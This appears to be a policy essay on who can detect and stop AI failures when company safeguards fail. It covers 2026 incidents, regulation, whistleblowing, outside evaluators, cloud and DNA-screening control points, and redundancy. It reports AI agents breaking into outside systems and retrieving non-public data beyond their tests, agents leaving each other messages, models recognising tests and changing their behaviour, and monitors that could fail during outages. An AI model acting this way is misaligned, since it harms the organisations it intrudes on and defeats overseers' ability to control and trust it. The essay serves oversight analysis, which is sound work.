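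Once Parliament knew about the incident, it and the government could respond, but they could not recover the data that the agent had retrieved. A senior manager gave a public account at the hearing, and a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of documents in November. The government set up a task force, began a review of its own computer systems and considered compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By December it was planning an AI safety law for 2027.

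### Anthropic and Grok

On 30 July, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured security tests that went back to April. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted cyber tests run by outside parties and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified at the Australian hearing that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. The committee had no practical way to check this without access to Anthropic's records.

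The failure of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was different because it was public. From late December 2025, users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which anyone could then see on X. Victims, journalists and researchers could find and count the images without the company's help.

Governments could also act without first learning the facts from xAI. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying users, which left the problem largely unsolved, and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, but the apps remained available. New EU bans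 on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the images spread and long after anyone could control the copies.

### The cases compared

| Incident | What failed | Who noticed first | Who stopped it | Who made it public | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's sandbox and its response to early warnings | Hugging Face, within five days | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | Hugging Face, then OpenAI for its own role | The copying of private code and data |
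| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI's control of a research agent, and the portal's security | OpenAI, after 54 days | Nobody while it was happening | The Australian prime minister, after three months | The retrieval of non-public data |
| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | A network configuration at OpenAI | OpenAI, within days | OpenAI | OpenAI | The model's brief contact with the internet |
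| Grok, from December 2025 | xAI's limits on images | Users and victims, almost at once | xAI in steps, after blocks and public pressure | The images were already public | The spread of copies |

In two of the four cases, someone outside the AI company noticed the failure first. Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems closely, and Grok's images were public. When the victim wasn't monitoring and the harm left no public trace, as with Medicare, detection depended on the company that had caused the harm.

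Acting without the company was even harder. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not turn them off. Services Australia could repair its portal only after OpenAI had told it about the weakness, and METR could publish its findings but had no power to order anything. Grok was the exception, because two governments could block it in their countries without its maker's agreement. They could do so because Grok was a public service with users to cut off. An unreleased model has no public users to cut off, and in the other three cases only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source.

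Outsiders noticed the failure first in two of the four cases, but four cases are too few to estimate a general rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 93% of incidents. They aren't a random sample, because three come from one company and the record, as with nuclear accidents, leaves out most failures that a backup caught quietly and any that nobody has noticed yet.

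OpenAI probably has the data to better estimate how often the victims of a failed AI safeguard detect the failure themselves. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing test and training records back to November 2025. If OpenAI published the share of those organisations that had noticed something before it contacted them, that would be a fairly direct measure.

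## Can regulators and the public make up for weak company safeguards?

Regulators and the public can only partly make up for weak company safeguards. Most American laws on advanced AI hold a developer to standards it writes itself, so a company that openly lowers them may leave a regulator with little to enforce. The European Union has stronger powers but has barely begun to use them. Employees, journalists and outside researchers can still help by raising the alarm, provided they can find out what the company is doing and someone with authority responds.

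### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and built it on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. Many other companies later modelled their frameworks on this policy.

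Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It used to promise security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, but now only recommends this for the industry.

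Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it concluded that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

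This reflects a collective action problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each release a model with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 5%. If one stops, the total falls to about 4%, or to about 4.5% if its customers move to a rival and raise that rival's risk by half. The company that stops bears the whole cost of this reduction. If all five decide to continue for that reason, the risk stays at about 5%.

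Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily think the policy was a binding promise. Williams and Freund found the warning in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

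Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But they worry that dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding such reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version of its reports.

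Anthropic's old pledge to pause may have been useful even if the company would never have paused. It gave outsiders a simple test, because releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have been a visible breach. A Risk Report in which Anthropic judges the danger too high but defends the release anyway contains more information, but journalists and politicians would probably react less strongly to it.

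Anthropic can also change its policy faster than legislators change laws. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and 8 July.

### What the law can reach

To act against a developer that lowers its standards, officials need a way to find out and a rule that the developer has broken. The table compares their position in December 2026.

| Backstop | What officials can find out | What they can compel | Position in December 2026 |
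|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers from staff, results of their own tests | Corrections, fines, withdrawal of a model from the EU market | Powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | Fines, including for breaking the company's own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Fines | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
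| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony that it demands | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Inquiry under way |
| White House accord | What the companies choose to share | Nothing | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

Illinois will add compulsory outside audits, but only from 2028.

The EU rules come closest to replacing a pledge that a company has dropped. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control over a model, even if they rewrite their own policies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission*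 (2026).

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In one, the Commission asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. On 11 October, the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies, and that the requests did not imply any breach. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider of general-purpose models or restricted a model.

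That is fast for a regulator but slow for a safeguard. On 11 October, 82 days had passed since OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Even if the Commission had acted that day, a regulator with an average response time of 82 days would act before a harm occurred only 27% of the time if the harm took 30 days on average, and 82% of the time if it took a year on average.

The AI Office is also small for its task. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies around the world. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models, but it will depend heavily on developers' tests until those are ready. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and it isn't clear how much the AI Office could do about a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one behind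 most of the Hugging Face attack.

California can obtain some information about such internal use. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for it. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can rewrite the policy without necessarily changing the document the law covers.

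New York's law follows the same model and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Both states' laws therefore do more to inform outsiders than to limit what a company may decide.

The size of the possible fines also matters. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and would lose $200 million by delaying a release for a month to improve its safeguards. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of the company's revenue, so even if the company were sure to be fined, the fine would cost far less than the delay. The EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, here $1.5 billion, so a 14% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the delay. This comparison leaves out damage to the company's reputation and assumes that regulators impose the maximum, which they may not.

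### Enforcing a promise that a company can withdraw

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), but it has no special AI law to enforce. On 30 September it confirmed an inquiry, already under way, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had also just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

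The demand for marketing materials suggests that the FTC could build a case by comparing what a company told customers with what it did. A company that advertises a safeguard and leaves it out may be deceiving people. If the company publicly withdrew the promise first, deception is harder to prove, though the FTC could still argue that the practice is unfair. The agency had announced no violations when it confirmed the inquiry. Its chairman also sits on a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget, seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

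*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a self-regulatory accord that technology leaders signed at the White House the day before the FTC's confirmation. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A signatory that falls short would face embarrassment, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge.

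### Police patrols and fire alarms

An office with a few dozen new staff can't inspect everything that AI companies do. The US Congress has the same difficulty, because it has to supervise a huge number of government decisions. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two methods of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it, the overseer goes looking for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, the overseer gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch for problems, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms, and that critics were wrong to accuse it of neglecting its duty.

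Reports from users and researchers can uncover more faults than inspections do. Suppose ten of 100 AI systems have a serious fault and inspectors can examine five systems a year, chosen at random. On average, they find one faulty system every two years. If users and researchers notice and report four of the ten faults in a year, they find eight times as many as the inspectors. But outsiders cannot report faults they have no way of noticing, as with OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal.

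Besides monitoring AI companies itself, the EU has set up ways for others to report problems. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may notice faults early because they use the model every day, though some will hesitate to report a supplier they can't easily replace.

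A warning also has to be believable. A regulator who receives ten complaints a week from a company's rivals and can't check any of them may start to ignore them.

### Who uncovered corporate fraud

Research on business fraud tests how patrols and alarms compare in practice. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further checks left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom.

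For each case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the fraud. The company's own managers or board revealed it in 64 cases. The table shows who revealed the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who uncovered the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
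| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% | 8% |

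Auditors, the SEC and other regulators together uncovered only 46 of these frauds, or 30%. The SEC, which polices the securities markets, found ten.

Dyck and colleagues explain this mainly by how easily people can get information. Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas an SEC official has to search thousands of companies for it. The same advantage may explain why industry regulators and other agencies uncovered twice as many cases as the SEC, since a regulator already examining a company's drugs or power stations may find false accounts by chance.

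People who can see evidence of fraud also need a reason to report it. Auditors could see the books, but half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed it. Journalists had a stronger motive because they tended to get better jobs after breaking such a story. Bigger frauds also make bigger stories, which fits journalists' much larger share in the weighted column.

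Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. But under American law, people who report fraud against the government receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In health care, where such rewards are most likely, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues detected no effect from the legal protection for whistleblowers that Congress introduced in 2002.

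The study can't count frauds that fear of the SEC prevented, that a board stopped early, or that nobody has found, so it doesn't show that official overseers are useless. The auditors' share also rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and new auditing rules. Employees may have secretly helped some of the journalists, in which case the table understates the employees' role.

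### Would employees raise the alarm about AI?

AI companies lack some of the monitors in the table. Short sellers and analysts, who uncovered 28% of the frauds, mostly watch publicly traded companies. They would start watching an AI company that listed on the stock market, as Anthropic was preparing to do in 2026, but they would look for dangers to the share price, not necessarily to the public.

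That makes employees especially important. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess critical safety risks at large developers from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger. It also requires these developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's tool lets people report confidentially to the AI Office. Neither offers a reward, and the fraud study suggests that rewards may be more effective than protection. Rewards for reporting Medicare fraud can come from the stolen money, but an AI safety problem may not involve any.

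The number of people who know about a problem also matters. If 20 employees know that a safeguard is missing and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five know, it is 23%. Anthropic's new policy may help, since Williams and Freund note that it shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular staff and lets them report violations anonymously. But the employees' decisions aren't really independent, because fear of dismissal, loyalty, or owning company stock can keep all 20 silent.

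No employee is known to have raised the alarm in public in any of the four 2026 incidents compared in the last section. The OpenAI staff who saw the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack may not have understood them well enough to recognize the danger, and rewards or protections for whistleblowers would not have changed that.

Employees have also spoken as a group. Engadget reports that executives and employees at AI companies have called for government intervention. Such calls show politicians that insiders are worried, and are hard to dismiss as complaints from outsiders who don't understand the technology. But regulators can't tell from a general warning which system to inspect.

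A more specific campaign had a better outcome. OpenAI had planned to end its founding non-profit's control over its business. In April 2025, a group including former OpenAI employees and legal scholars published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Nobody can say how much the letter contributed, but conditions favored the campaign. OpenAI had announced its plan, so the campaigners didn't need inside information, and the two attorneys general had legal authority over the non-profit.

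Campaigners who question the safety of an unreleased model usually have neither advantage. SB 53 makes it easier for them to compare a company's published framework and reports and point out contradictions, but they can't see what the company left out. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, add that such groups need lasting funding to stay independent, and alliances with regulators who can act on the groups' findings.

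### Evaluators whom the company lets in

Outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research can see more than campaigners because developers give them access. But developers also decide what the evaluators may study, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability under which an overseer must be able to learn what a company did, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Invited evaluators can learn a good deal about what a company did and have some power to make it explain itself, but they have almost no power to impose consequences. Rost also warns that even full access may not be enough, because recent models can recognise some tests and change their behaviour.

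In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this whatever others did. Sam Altman promised the same month that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators already inside a company could notice a problem before it does harm. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI in May might have asked why its agents were leaving each other messages.

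Critics can object that evaluators who need a company's consent are not independent of it. The record of the auditors supports this objection. They also worked inside the companies they checked, and those companies could replace them. An evaluator who wants to keep working inside Anthropic or OpenAI may soften a finding without being told to, and METR's investigators came close to acknowledging this about their own report.

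Anthropic's plan for outside review of its Risk Reports has the same weakness. The company appoints the reviewers itself. It requires them to be free of major conflicts of interest and promises that their review will be public, but Williams and Freund note that the review is compulsory only under narrow conditions. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to do this work more widely. If that is right, a company could help create such organisations by promising to hire them.

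Regulators may check the evaluators too. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reports that the FTC is also expected to examine METR. The examination could reveal whether METR's dependence on the companies affects its work, but it could equally discourage a small non-profit from doing that work.

Inspectors can work inside a company without its consent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the operator can't send them away. They know the plant almost as well as its staff do, and they report to an agency that can shut it down. AI regulators would struggle to hire enough people with the right skills because AI companies pay far more, but they wouldn't have to employ all the evaluators directly. A law could let the current evaluators keep working inside the companies,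 but have the regulator choose them and pay them with a fee collected from the developers.

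## What can infrastructure providers stop, and what can they not see?

Infrastructure providers can cut off a customer within hours, without a court order or the AI developer's consent, which journalists and invited evaluators cannot do. Most providers know who their customers are and what they have bought, but very little about how they use it. Providers can do the most to stop a harmful plan when it requires something they can inspect, such as an order for DNA.

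### Six places to intervene

| Control point | What the operator can stop | What the operator knows | Does it work without the AI developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and exporters | Growth in a buyer's computing power | The buyer and the number of chips | Yes |
| Data centres and clouds | Training and heavy use by a customer | Identity, payments and amount of computing, but seldom the content | Yes, unless the developer owns the data centre |
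| App stores | Distribution to phones | The app and complaints about it, but not users' conversations | Yes, but only the developer can change the model |
| Code and model repositories | Easy downloads | The uploaded files, but not what people do with their copies | Yes |
| DNA synthesis firms | Delivery of sequences they recognise as dangerous | The order and the customer | Yes |
| Operators of software and networks | Break-ins to their own systems | Activity on those systems | Mostly, though tracing an attack may take the developer's records |

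The earliest controls are on chips. The US government requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. This limits the computing power buyers have for training and running AI, including for harmless projects, but it doesn't remove models that already exist.

Data centres also store closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025.

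An app store's power is narrower, because people can usually still reach a service through a website after the store removes its app. Apple and Google did not remove Grok when US senators asked them to.

### What a cloud provider could find out

Cloud providers could look for misuse in several ways, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on governing AI beyond the model itself. They could check customers' identities before renting them computers, and use software to scan customers' activity for signs of dangerous work, such as developing a pathogen. They could also watch for unusual amounts of computing, because some kinds of misuse, such as searching code for weaknesses, work better the longer a model runs.

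These checks are more useful together. Suppose a content scan wrongly flags 1% of a million honest customers, and a check on computing use wrongly flags 2%. If the errors were independent, only 200 customers would set off both, so staff could investigate those instead of 10,000 or more. The real number would be higher, because a security company that legitimately searches for software flaws may set off both. Verified identities help staff clear such customers. But if staff investigate only customers who set off both checks, someone who sets off just one gets through.

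Privacy law and contracts may forbid much of this monitoring. A provider that hosts a model for its customers can keep and inspect selected logs, but one that only rents out machines would need new techniques to check data without its staff seeing it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has investigated in depth whether the monitoring is legally, technically and commercially feasible.

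### When anyone can download the model

These controls are hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. The developer can't read users' conversations, close their accounts or make them install a corrected version. Safety training comes with the download, but users can undo it by training the model further. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it doesn't stop someone who finds a copy elsewhere.

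A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and this technical safeguard still partly works after the model is released. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

The loss of the other safeguards matters more when open models are more capable. Using data from 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, scored Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE. A clear gap remained, although index points can't be converted into months of lead.

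Users can narrow that gap by letting an open model work for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. People who need a lot of extra computing power to do this often get it from a cloud provider. This makes the cloud a more important control point when the developer's own controls are gone.

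When an open model has lost its safeguards, the remaining layers have to improve a great deal to make up for the loss. For example, if a developer's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get help with making a virus, and DNA synthesis firms independently stop 80% of the rest, 20 of every 1,000 attempts get past both. Without the developer's safeguards, 200 get past the firms. To bring the number back to 20, the firms would have to miss only 2% of attempts instead of 20%.

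Some harms have no such later layer. A man who makes sexualised images of a classmate with a model on his own computer needs nothing from any provider until he posts them. An attack on a computer network does have to get past the network's defences, but their quality depends on the victim.

Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators could use an open model after filters on closed models blocked their requests.

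### DNA synthesis screening

Screening DNA orders works the same way whether a customer used an open model, a closed one or none. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how a company compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

Many large DNA synthesis firms screen orders voluntarily, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common protocol. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, calls for enforceable rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a firm that skips it may win customers from firms that don't.

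The United States has moved slowly towards compulsory screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* reports that the first official guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, but in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

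The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify who their customers are and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, until about October 2027.

Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 welcome the policy but say that it doesn't cover machines already in laboratories or other ways of altering DNA, and that the agency supervising it may not get enough money. It also leaves out buyers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close that gap with existing legislative text. One bill, described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would have the Secretary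 of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support is useful, but the law would require little of them, since DNA companies would do most of the work.

The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but neither step created a legal duty by itself. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That would matter most in China, which has about 34% of the world's providers by ChinaTalk's count.

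A few suppliers that don't screen can undo much of the others' work. Suppose 95 of 100 suppliers screen perfectly and five don't screen at all. A customer who tries one supplier at random has a 5% chance of getting a dangerous order filled, but one who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If suppliers shared their refusals and the police stepped in after the fifth refusal, the customer's chance would be 23%. Records also help after a failure. The excerpt from GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* says investigators should be able to trace a threat to its source even if no single order looked suspicious.

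Even providers that participate in screening can miss dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening tools missed some AI-altered versions of such sequences, and still missed a few after an update.

### Few providers, large failures

Control is easier when a few companies dominate a market. Nvidia has more than half of the market for the chips that run AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). A government that wanted AI chips to reveal their location could therefore cover much of the market by persuading Nvidia alone. Persuading one DNA supplier would not achieve as much. But a fault at one company can stop thousands of services if they all depend on it.

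On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began disrupting services that relied on its data centres in Northern Virginia. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces it to the software that updates DNS, the internet's address book, for one of the company's databases.

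AWS ran three independent copies of the program that installs new address lists, so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. A second copy was deleting outdated lists and deleted this one too, although it was now in use. This left the database without an address, and none of the copies could repair the damage. As at Überlingen, the redundant parts worked separately but interfered with each other.

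Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. They spent most of the remaining time dealing with the consequences. A system that manages AWS's servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and the company had no established procedure for recovering it. Later, an automatic health check took working equipment out of service because it was testing new machines before their network connections were ready. Engineers had to turn off the automatic response to that check.

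An outage like this could leave an AI agent running without its safeguards. During the AWS failure, machines that were already running carried on, but customers couldn't start new ones. An agent already at work might have continued while its monitor couldn't start. A developer can prevent this by making the agent stop whenever the monitor doesn't respond, but then every such outage also stops harmless work.

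### Providers with a stake in their customers

A provider that can stop a developer may have financial reasons not to. Nvidia backs Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026, it also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

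Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has promised that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. That promise may reassure competitors, but it doesn't cover whether the site would remove a popular model that turned out to be dangerous. Nvidia has a reason to want people to keep using such models, because they run on the chips it sells.

An owner of Hugging Face with a stake in OpenAI might have had more influence over how much Hugging Face published about OpenAI's part in the July attack than over its first statement. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, so such an owner would have had no special reason to prevent that announcement.

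The big cloud companies have similar ties. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. A cloud company that cut off a developer it had invested in would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its investment.

Technology companies cut each other off when their own interests are at risk. After SpaceX bought the company behind the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it couldn't be sure SpaceX would keep to the contract, according to The Indian Express. A supplier may have less reason to act on a danger to the public, unless a law makes the supplier liable. DNA firms can refuse business more easily, since they generally have no stake in AI developers and lose only the order they refuse.

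### Making the targets harder to hit

Network operators can protect themselves without knowing whether an attacker is a person or an AI agent. They can require a second proof of identity at login, divide their network so that an intruder can't reach all of it, and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. AI can help with the repairs. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that in 2025 reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit an unknown flaw.

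Attackers can use the same abilities, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find 10% of them independently, and defenders repair what they find. Attackers are left with nine usable flaws. If AI helps both sides find 50%, that number rises to 25, but at 90% it falls back to nine. Equal progress can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Attackers are left with fewer flaws if both sides tend to find the same ones. But if a hospital doesn't install the repairs, attackers could use every flaw they find against it, which at 90% means 90 flaws.

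Bengio and colleagues count such measures as part of societal resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. They call current efforts for AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI.

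Lack of funding is part of the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants to protect societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. AI developers bear only some of the costs of the harm their products might do, so they have limited reason to pay for society's defences.

Restoring one service can also depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recovery arrangements may even depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace.

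The AWS outage came close to this. Engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could proceed with the recovery. Customers couldn't file support requests for almost three hours. The support centre had switched to another region as planned, and it was designed to skip a check on customers' accounts if the check failed. But the check returned wrong answers instead of failing, so the centre blocked legitimate customers.

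The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. A company that ran its servers on AWS and planned to coordinate its emergency response over Signal would have lost both at the same time. It could have discovered this problem beforehand by practising its recovery without AWS or anything that runs on it.

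## When is it a mistake to rely on another layer?

It is a mistake to rely on another layer if nobody has checked that it would still work after the first one fails. A company makes this mistake if it plans to run its emergency response to an AWS outage over Signal, which itself depends on AWS. A less obvious mistake is to add a layer that weakens the others, by introducing a new fault or by making people less careful.

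### How extra guards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. He described three ways this could happen.

Adding guards can introduce a shared fault, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. Every guard knows the site's routines, and any of them might secretly work for the attackers. If, for illustration, one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance. An insider who can switch off the alarms may defeat the whole force, even if the other 49 guards are loyal.

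Guards may also leave the work to each other, which Sagan calls social shirking. A guard who knows that four colleagues are watching the same fence may watch it less closely, whereas a backup pump runs no worse with another pump beside it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that don't affect each other's performance. He adds that the problem arises in almost any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

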